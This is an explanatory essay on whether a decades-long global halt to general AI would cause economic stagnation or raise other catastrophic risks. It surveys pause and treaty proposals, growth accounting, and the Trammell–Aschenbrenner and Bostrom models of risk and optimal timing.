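# Stagnation and civilizational decline as costs of a decades-long halt to advanced AI

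## What a decades-long halt would stop, and how its costs are counted

General AI means computer systems that do most kinds of intellectual work, up to and beyond the human level. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop anyone in the world from building more capable general AI until people know how to do it safely, which some of them expect to take decades. They mainly fear that humanity would lose control of systems much more capable than itself and might not survive.

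A common objection to a decades-long halt is that if general AI would have restored growth, a world without it may stagnate, run out of money for pensions, or stay exposed for longer to other catastrophes. Many societies are ageing, some have begun to shrink, and some economists argue that an hour of research now yields less than it once did. People who disagree about the cost of a halt are often making different assumptions about what would happen with it and without it.

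From here on, a *halt* means an enforced worldwide stop to building more capable general AI, lasting roughly 20 to 50 years. Unless the text says otherwise, people keep using the systems they already have during the halt. The *baseline* is the future without a halt.

### Slowdowns, pauses and halts

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about much shorter delays. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent the time on alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He added that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable"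 and instead proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly better model to help build the next one.

The delay from such measures is small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a waiting period of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. For the 14-day version that Anthropic said it would try, he estimated delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. The 2023 open letter, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes as the earlier high point of such demands, asked for a pause of at least six months. In an economy growing at 4% a year, a five-month delay to everything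 would leave people less than 2% poorer at any given date than they would otherwise have been, which is too small a loss to raise fears of civilizational decline.

*AI 2040* is a plan of intermediate length from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040, while AI development continues under supervision throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

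Proposals for stops of decades, or of no stated length, come from a smaller group, which now includes some legislators. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, helped make the case for a treaty widely known. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, describes a global moratorium that might require decades of research before anyone could safely lift it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, drafts a treaty to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, proposes measures to prevent superintelligence for the next 20 years. In February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the British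 upper house, called for the United Kingdom to lead the way to a moratorium. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* took up the terms of a 2025 public statement, whose signatories wanted a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants superintelligent AI banned worldwide. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), he wrote that slowing down would do nothing about the threat, and pointed to a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced on 8 September. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in Britain and the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are behind the American effort, and Mint's *Bernie Sanders echoes Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on slowing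 down development* describes Sanders's bill as a permanent ban.

The cost of these proposals is hard to state partly because most have no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions once alignment researchers had a track record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk, but they do not want to rely on that being enough.

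The proposals also differ in what they forbid. Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. If governments could stop development just short of superintelligence, companies might still build systems that did a great deal of human work, and the economic loss would be much smaller than under a halt at today's level. Scher and colleagues think it is too dangerous to go that far, because systems near human level could automate AI research and very quickly bring superintelligence closer. Their treaty would therefore stop progress earlier, as would a halt in the sense used here.

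### Three versions of a halt

Under a plain freeze, firms and households would keep the general systems they have, and nobody would train better ones. Existing AI would still add something to growth for a while, because firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. A freeze on all machine learning would also end work on narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or the weather.

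Few people propose halting all AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted explicitly exempts application-specific systems, such as self-driving cars, from its freeze. It caps the computing power for training runs, and inspectors check that owners of large groups of chips use them for permitted purposes. The cost of such a halt depends on how many of the benefits people expect from general AI, above all in medicine, could come from specialised tools. The treaty would still hinder work on those tools somewhat, because it also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that this restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

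The harshest version of a halt would also cut back computing power. If governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues consider this option but reject it because they want people to keep the safe use of present models. Under a cutback, those models would become scarce and expensive to run, narrow AI would have to compete for the remaining chips, and industries unrelated to AI might lose access to advanced processors. The argument that a halt would do little harm because people would keep their existing tools therefore does not apply to this version.

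### Where growth comes from

Economists divide the growth of an economy's output among three sources. Output rises when more people work. It rises when workers have more capital, such as machines, buildings and software. And it rises when the same workers with the same capital produce more than before. The name for this last source is total factor productivity, output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. Nobody observes it directly: statisticians take the growth of output, subtract what labour and capital account for, and assign the remainder to productivity. In symbols,

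growth of output = growth of productivity + *α* × growth of capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour,

where *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in many rich countries.

If productivity grows by 1% a year, capital by 2% and the workforce by 0.5%, output grows by 2%. If the workforce instead shrinks by 0.5% a year, as it does when large generations retire and smaller ones replace them, output growth drops to about 1.3%. If productivity growth also halves, output growth drops to about 0.8%.

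Ageing harms the economy through the labour term, while a halt harms it through the productivity term. A halt would not reduce the workforce or take away techniques already in use, but it would prevent the inventions and better methods that general AI would have produced. Those might have compensated for the workers lost to ageing, so a halt removes one possible solution to that problem. How much this matters depends on what other solutions there are.

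This division is slightly too simple. A system that does most intellectual work could fill in for the missing workers directly, however statisticians classify it, so a halt would mean losing a substitute for labour as well as faster invention. Lower productivity growth also discourages investment. In the textbook model of long-run growth, with *α* at a third, one percentage point less productivity growth eventually lowers growth in output per worker by about one and a half points.

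A halt would reduce investment at once. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of the roughly 2% growth in American output over the previous year. The article also puts the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2027 at more than $1 trillion. Stopping the training of better models would remove much of the reason for that spending, and a recession could well follow. But this cost would last only a few years, because builders, engineers and lenders would find other work in time. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract that full percentage point from growth for four decades.

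### Slower growth, stagnation, decline and collapse

Small differences in growth rates become large ones over the length of a halt. The table starts from an income per person of 100.

| Growth per year | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 110 | 122 | 128 |
| 1% | 122 | 149 | 164 |
| 2% | 149 | 221 | 269 |
| 4% | 219 | 480 | 711 |

People get richer in every row of the table. A country whose growth falls from 2% to 1% a year has *slower growth*, but after 40 years its people are still about 50% richer than at the start. *Stagnation* means that growth in output per person stays close to zero for decades, and the 0.5% row comes near it. *Decline* is a lasting fall in a society's wealth, knowledge or ability to govern itself. If income shrank by 0.5% a year, it would fall from 100 to 82 over the same 40 years. *Collapse* is a breakdown of government,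 trade and food supply so severe that a large part of the population dies or the society stops functioning as a society. Evidence for one of these conditions is often weak evidence for the next. A fall in a country's total output is not necessarily decline, because incomes can rise while the economy shrinks if the population is falling by 1% a year.

The cost of a halt depends on which two rows one compares. If general AI would have raised growth from 2% to 4%, income after 40 years of a halt is 221 instead of 480, a loss of 54%. If AI would only have held growth at 2%, while ageing and harder research would otherwise reduce it to 1%, income is 149 instead of 221, a loss of a third. Someone who is pessimistic about growth under a halt and optimistic about AI compares 122 with 480, a loss of three-quarters. If growth would be 1% with or without a halt, the halt costs no income.

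The income gap widens slowly, so its size in the final year also overstates the loss over the whole period. With annual growth of 1% instead of 2%, income in year 40 is 33% lower, but total income over the 40 years is only about 20% lower. The gap in year 40 can be described as a 20-year delay, because the slower-growing country has just reached the income that the faster one had in year 20.

Some baselines lie far outside the table's range. Rodriguez and Cox, in their introduction to *AI 2040*, write that even this slowdown would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Whether they mean that the economy doubles or that its growth rate does, a few years of it would far exceed the 4% row. A 40-year halt looks ruinously expensive against such a baseline, but the people who think this growth is possible also tend to think that an unrestrained race would end in disaster. Both beliefs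 rest on how capable they expect the systems to become, so it would be inconsistent to take the high growth from their forecasts and leave out the danger.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. If the baseline has a 90% chance of an income of 480 and a 10% chance of extinction, counted as zero income, its average is 432. That is still nearly double the 221 of a halted world that grows at 2%, so at those odds average income cannot justify a halt. Defenders of a halt instead count extinction as a different kind of loss from a lower standard of living.

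### The positions and what divides them

Some opponents of a halt hold that stagnation is itself dangerous, because a society that stops advancing stays longer at a stage where it can destroy itself and has fewer means of protection. Others object that many people alive now would die of diseases that general AI might have cured in time. Supporters of a halt reply that the losses are modest, or worth accepting to avoid extinction. Some economists and philosophers consider low growth acceptable in rich countries, or even desirable, for reasons unrelated to AI.

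They differ partly over values, such as how much weight future generations deserve against the present one. But they also rely on different answers to questions of fact:

- How much would general AI raise growth, and how soon?
- How fast will populations and workforces shrink over the next half-century?
- Would research slow to a crawl without general AI, or merely go on getting more expensive?
- Can ageing states pay for pensions, health care and their debts when growth is low?
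- Does Japan, which has lived with slow growth and ageing since about 1990, show that a society can bear them?
- How much could narrow AI and a limited supply of computing power still deliver?
- Could later retirement, migration, higher birth rates or more spending on research do part of the work people expect of AI?
- Would a ban on one technology make governments and voters readier to restrain others?

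These answers matter more to some arguments than to others. The argument that stagnation leads to catastrophe holds only if research slows badly and the other remedies fail. The complaint about lost cures holds even if the economy grows at a healthy 2%, as long as general AI would have found those cures sooner. The claim that a halt would do little harm depends heavily on what narrow AI can do. Defenders of low growth can accept most of the forecasts, but they still have to show that a state with an ageing population can pay its bills.

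## The case that stagnation raises the risk of catastrophe

Some opponents of a halt accept that AI is dangerous but think stagnation would be worse in a world where several states have nuclear weapons and biologists are getting better at engineering pathogens.

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, model this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and ask how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that one ever happens. They compare a baseline in which all technology advances along a given path with faster and slower movement along the same path. In the abstract of a 2025 revision, they object that other economists have studied settings in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". They conclude that the rate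 of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

### Slower progress means longer exposure

Write *A* for the level of technology and δ(*A*) for the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe at that level. In the simplest model δ depends on nothing but *A*, and it is never zero. A level of technology can have both dangerous and protective features. If many people can engineer pathogens, the hazard is higher; if doctors can detect new diseases early and make vaccines, it is lower. The probability that civilization survives to date *t* is

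*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫ δ(*A*) d*t*),

with the integral running from today to *t*. The integral is the cumulative risk, the hazard of all the years added together. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 95% over 50 years, 37% over 1,000 years and less than 0.005% over 10,000 years.

As long as technology keeps rising, society passes through each level exactly once. One can therefore add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

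∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) × 1/(d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

The new factor, 1/(d*A*/d*t*), is the time society spends at each level. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year over some range of technology, and it takes 100 years to cross that range. The cumulative risk is 0.2, and the chance of crossing without a catastrophe is 82%. At half the speed, the crossing takes 200 years and the chance drops to 67%, even though the technologies are the same.

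If the total risk over all future levels of technology is finite, moving faster lowers it. If it is infinite, a catastrophe will eventually happen whether or not progress temporarily speeds up. So in this model acceleration never reduces the chance of long-term survival, even when it makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner.

If technology stays at one level forever, the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at some positive value. That risk accumulates, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and with enough repeats, one would presumably end in disaster.

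This certainty depends on the stagnation lasting forever. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, concluded from the revised paper that freezing progress in a dangerous world "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe", which is true if the freeze never ends. A complete 50-year standstill at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.05 to cumulative risk, which multiplies the chance of long-term survival by about 0.95. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example on the same scale, in which a sudden ten-year leap forward raises a 65% chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner claimed that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". Losing 5% of humanity's prospects is substantial if those prospects are vast, but a large enough reduction in some other risk can make up for it.

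The model also gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. Many writers on existential risk believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to almost nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have mostly asserted this with little defence. If he is right to doubt it, civilization's long-run chance of survival is zero however fast technology advances, so a halt cannot lower it. His doubt is also a problem for many supporters of a halt. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, preventing a catastrophe now is worth much less if later centuries are just as dangerous, because humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy the benefit. Anyone who justifies a halt by the enormous future it would protect must therefore also believe that the danger will eventually pass.

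### Whether wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer Thorstad with an economic reason why the danger might pass: safety is a luxury, and richer people buy more of it. In their second model a society can consume everything its technology allows, or give up part of that to be safer. If *x* is the share it consumes, consumption is *A* × *x* and the hazard is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

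where *k* is a constant. With *x* fixed, better technology always makes the world more dangerous, so the authors are not assuming that progress is benign. But because β is larger than α, a society that keeps its consumption level and spends all its gains on safety can bring the hazard down.

A planner who discounts the future chooses *x* at each date. While people are poor, additional consumption matters so much to them that they adopt every new technology, and the hazard climbs. As they get richer, additional consumption is worth less and survival is worth more, so they eventually make sacrifices for safety and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is the paper's "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the claim that pollution grows and then shrinks as countries develop. The hazard falls fast enough for a real chance of long-term survival only if γ, which measures how quickly additional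 consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. The model uses 1.5, in line with common estimates.

In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 0.1% comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and they chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear. But if the curve has roughly this shape, a halt that slowed growth would keep the world near its peak for longer.

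In this model, an endless slowdown in technological growth could be as fatal as a full stop. If technology grows only like *t*^*n*, its growth rate falls over time, and survival is possible only if *n* is greater than (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. Under the model, opponents of a halt therefore have reason to worry about research getting steadily harder, as well as about research stopping.

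There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy (2023) notes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the share of research spending that goes to health has risen, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has increased sharply since 1970. But people who pay for medicine or clean air get much of the benefit themselves, while most of the benefit of paying to prevent extinction goes to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider this figure far too low for their purposes because it excludes the consumption people forgo due to regulation.

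Carl Shulman, who works on existential risk, doubts that consumption is what matters. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, he argued that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Growth then pays for better weapons as well as better protection. He and Elliott Thornley have also argued that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their result assumes optimal policy, and that bad policy could weaken or even reverse it. They add that policy failures would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is easy to imagine, since the rivalry between nuclear powers has persisted through decades of rising incomes.

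The model does not support leaving technology alone either. The hazard falls because society eventually restricts dangerous technologies severely, and the paper explicitly rejects the idea that *x* should never fall far below 1. Some readers have still used the paper to argue against restraint. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

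### When the danger lies in the next step

So far the danger has come from living with technologies that already exist, which is called *state risk*. *Transition risk* comes from introducing new ones, and it describes the fear of losing control of AI better, because the critical moment is when someone builds a system that people cannot control. To capture it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on how fast technology advances:

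δ = *k* × *A*^α × (d*A*/d*t*)^ζ × *x*^β.

The exponent ζ measures how strongly danger responds to speed. Policy aside, speed makes no difference to cumulative risk when ζ is 1, because two risky experiments in the same year are exactly as dangerous as one in each of two years. Charles Jones's model of the trade-off between AI-driven growth and extinction works this way. Faster progress raises cumulative risk if ζ is greater than 1, because experiments are then more dangerous when run at the same time than when spread out, and lowers it if ζ is less than 1.

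For any positive ζ, complete stagnation is the safest path, because without new technology there is no transition risk and society never reaches the more dangerous levels. A permanent stop is therefore safe if all the danger lies in new technology, but it makes catastrophe certain if all the danger lies in existing technology. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* wrote that "stagnation might be better" if risk is low now and there is a high peak ahead. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, another forum post, distinguishes knowing how to make something from making it. A civilization that knew how to build advanced AI but never built it might be quite safe.

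A temporary halt gains much less from this. Suppose people resume after 50 years and take the same steps with the same chance of disaster. If ζ is 1, their total transition risk is unchanged, but they have lived through 50 more years of state risk. The halt reduces total risk only if something happens in those years to make the later steps safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which time does bring safety. Let the hazard be *A* × *z*, where *z* falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² because safety tools and policies improve over time, regardless of what happens to the rest of technology. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If *A* never grows, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%, the best of the three. Supporters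 of a halt have a world like this in mind, where researchers keep learning how to control AI while its capabilities stand still. Their opponents reply that much of this knowledge comes only from studying more capable systems.

If both kinds of risk are present, there may be a safest speed. Suppose the hazard per year is *s* + *c* × *v*², where *v* is the speed of progress, *s* is the state risk and *c* measures how dangerous it is to hurry. Each unit of progress then carries a risk of *s*/*v* + *c* × *v*, which is very large when *v* is close to zero or very high, and lowest at *v* = √(*s*/*c*). A passage that 2PM reproduces from the 2025 version makes the general point that the safest growth rate may be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. That rate may be much lower than the current one if new technologies are far more dangerous than old ones.

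*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI alone. In its model, each month spent operating a dangerous system adds risk, as does each advance to a stronger one, and safety research reduces both risks. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's assumptions about an 18-month period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, that period ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety cuts this to 15%. By the last weeks of the period, another month's pause would do more harm than good, because the system in use is already very dangerous and few risky steps remain. This favours stopping early, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. If safety research achieved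 nothing, any pause in this model would increase the risk.

### The trade-off for a 50-year halt

A simple calculation can show how much the next steps must improve. Suppose that building advanced AI immediately carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that if it goes well, AI ends all other existential risk. The chance of survival is then 80%. After a 50-year halt at a background hazard of δ a year, AI carries a risk of *q*, and the chance of survival is exp(−50δ) × (1 − *q*). The halt is the safer choice if

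*q* < 1 − 0.8 × exp(50δ).

The third column of the table gives this limit. The last two columns concern the best length for a halt.

| Background hazard per year | Chance of a background catastrophe in 50 years | A 50-year halt pays if AI risk ends up below | Best wait if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if AI risk falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 19.6% | 53 years | 185 years |
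| 0.1% | 4.9% | 15.9% | 30 years | 72 years |
| 0.5% | 22.1% | no reduction is enough | 14 years | no wait |

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a 50-year halt lowers total risk as long as safety work in that time removes more than about a fifth of the original AI risk. At 0.01%, almost any improvement is enough. At 0.5%, the world runs a greater risk while it waits than it would have run by building AI at once, so the halt raises total risk even if the AI built in year 50 is perfectly safe. Above about 0.45% a year, no improvement in AI safety can make up for the risk of waiting.

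The best waiting times follow from a rule that Gan credits to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom (2026), who applies it to what people alive today stand to gain or lose. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces AI risk by more than the background hazard, δ, multiplied by the chance that AI would go well. If AI risk falls at a steady rate *r*, waiting should stop when that risk reaches δ/(δ + *r*). With a background hazard of 0.1% and AI risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to build AI is after 30 years, when its risk is down to 1%. The chance of survival is then about 96%. Waiting the full 50 years lowers that chance by about one percentage point, but it is still far better than the original 80%.

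Under Binder's rule, a high background hazard can be a reason to shorten a halt rather than reject it. If the background hazard is 0.5% a year, the 50-year halt is not worthwhile, but a 14-year halt raises the chance of survival from 80% to 89% if AI risk falls by 10% a year. If AI risk falls by only 2% a year, no halt is worthwhile. Someone who wants a halt of several decades therefore has to believe that the background hazard is fairly low and that safety research will keep making progress during the halt.

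Nobody knows the background hazard, and almost all the uncertainty is about dangers that people create. For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.006% over a 50-year halt. For dangers that people create, Clancy used forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half experts and half generalists with good forecasting records, debated such risks for months. The experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at about 10%, and the generalists put it at 4%. Clancy's estimates of the yearly risk of extinction from advanced biotechnology, based on the two groups' answers, differ by a factor of 140. That gap is wider than the whole range of the table, where the highest hazard is 50 times the lowest.

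The calculation also favours building AI immediately because it assumes that successful AI would remove every other danger. If AI removed only half the background hazard, the limit at 0.1% would rise from 15.9% to 18%. The hazard during a halt could also differ from today's. Clancy worries that language models will make it easier for terrorists to build biological weapons. A halt would keep those models from improving, but more capable AI might provide a defence against such weapons.

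### Stopping one technology or slowing all of them

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce risk more. They recommend favouring safety measures that are well targeted and slow general progress little.

A halt to general AI is, on paper, targeted. Under the versions that spare narrow AI, biologists could keep improving vaccines and engineers could keep improving solar panels. If such progress continues at a decent rate, society still moves through the dangerous levels of technology, only more slowly, and the proof that stagnation is fatal does not apply. But if general AI would have been responsible for most future progress, a ban on it would slow almost everything else, and the argument about longer exposure would apply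 almost fully. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much growth would remain without general AI.

Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that suppressing one would require ending all progress. Von Neumann thought any separation of useful from harmful research "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". Clancy replies that if powerful AI is close, even several years of developing protective technologies first could be valuable. That is a good argument for a short delay but a weaker one for a halt that has to last 50 years.

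### Stuck in an unsustainable state

The philosopher William MacAskill made the argument without equations in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He worries that growth could end at a level of technology that people cannot safely sustain. Had progress stopped in the 1920s, the world would have had to keep burning fossil fuels with no clean substitute. He compares humanity to a climber without ropes on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is, and whose best hope is to reach the top. He thinks stagnation would likely come from a shrinking supply of researchers rather than a ban, and that AI that could do research is one thing that might prevent it.

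MacAskill's 1920s example works because fossil fuels do cumulative damage and the technologies that could replace them had not yet been developed. Today solar panels, nuclear reactors and vaccines exist, and people could keep building them during a halt. The comparison is stronger for engineered pathogens, because the means of attack may become cheap before good defences exist.

Some go further and consider never building advanced AI an existential catastrophe in itself. In a 2013 classification, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one kind of existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but never achieve most of what it could have. Most defenders of a halt intend it to end, so this objection applies to their plan only if the halt might become permanent, perhaps because experts never agree that the conditions for lifting it have been met, or because the institutions that enforce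 it come to prefer it. The same calculation can include this risk. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1%, there is a 10% chance that the halt never ends, and a permanent halt counts as a total loss. AI risk must then fall below 6.6%, instead of 15.9%, for the halt to be worthwhile. If the chance of a permanent halt is above 15.9%, no reduction in AI risk is enough. This calculation doesn't apply for anyone who would be content if humanity never built advanced AI.

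The essay *Why safety is not safe* raises a different worry about permanence. In the past, when one civilization faltered, another carried on, but globalization may leave no outsider to take over. A worldwide halt would deliberately remove some of the remaining variety among societies. This matters most if societies under a halt decline, since those that only grow more slowly would not need an outsider to rescue them.

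Another essay, *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, warns against assuming that society will stay the same if its technology does. It grants that stasis may still be the less dangerous choice, since both options carry risks.

### Slow growth and hostile politics

Stagnation might change society for the worse through its politics. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people judge their standard of living against both their own past and other people. When most incomes are rising, nearly everyone can feel better off than before, and being ahead of the neighbours matters less. When incomes stop rising, people can feel successful only by outdoing someone else, and they become less generous to minorities, immigrants and the poor. Friedman supports this with long histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He admits a large exception,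 the Depression of the 1930s, when Americans responded with the New Deal while Germans turned to Hitler.

More recent research examines zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense. In a study of more than 20,000 Americans, Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva found less of it among people whose families had been upwardly mobile. In international surveys, they found less of it among people who had grown up in years of faster growth. Both findings fit Friedman's account of how growth affects attitudes. But Americans who thought in zero-sum terms wanted more redistribution and affirmative action as well as tighter limits on immigration, so slow growth does not seem to make people intolerant in every respect.

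Such attitudes are a long way from causing an existential catastrophe. They would have to do so through conflict, with resentful voters choosing more aggressive governments that build more weapons and cooperate less on preventing pandemics. If half a century of this doubled the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, a halt would have to bring AI risk below 11.6% instead of 15.9% to be worthwhile. Friedman's argument also depends on most people's incomes rising. If AI made the economy grow quickly but the gains went mainly to the owners of computing power, many households might feel that they were falling behind, and politics could turn hostile in the same way without a halt.

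## The case from what people alive today would lose

Most of today's adults would not live to see the end of a 50-year halt, so they would miss any cures for the diseases of old age that general AI might bring. The survival calculations in the previous section do not count this loss, so a 50-year wait appears almost harmless in them as long as civilization survives it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models this loss mathematically. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. He does not regard a world without superintelligence as safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, an analogy he prefers to other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. The patient may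 die in surgery, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates, and a successful operation would bring many healthy years. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may help if the patient lives long enough.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises average life expectancy when

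(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

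Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, because people could wait for AI to become safer. Most proposed halts are meant to end, so comparing an immediate launch with never launching overstates what people would lose from a halt. Under the same assumptions, a 20-year halt that ended in perfectly safe AI would give people alive today an average of 865 more years. They would do better with that halt only if an immediate launch had more than a 38% chance of killing everyone. For a 50-year halt, the threshold is 69%. At the 20% risk used in the previous section, the 50-year halt would reduce their expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 430, even though it could greatly improve humanity's chance of survival.

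### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, AI risk falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances, and people choose when to launch. They should wait until the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This resembles Binder's rule for humanity's survival, but the risk of waiting is now that each person may die in the meantime. That risk is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% background hazard in the earlier example. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, then under the model it is best to launch once the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19%.

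The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At a 3% discount rate, people value a year of life 3% less for every year they must wait for it.

| Initial AI risk | Risk removed per year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
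| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch at once |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 99% | 1% | 35.5 years | 97.0 years | 48.3 years |

Discounting the future makes people more willing to wait before launching advanced AI, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting also gives people a reason to launch sooner, because every year of delay postpones the better life.

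In the model, waiting for decades is best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but still achieves something. If research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it achieves nothing, waiting is pointless and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Even after a long wait, the launch can be dangerous. With an initial risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted model is after 14 years, when the risk is still 69%.

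A large fall in ordinary mortality would also justify a long wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then expose them to no more risk of death than about ten years at present rates, and most could expect to live to see a much safer launch.

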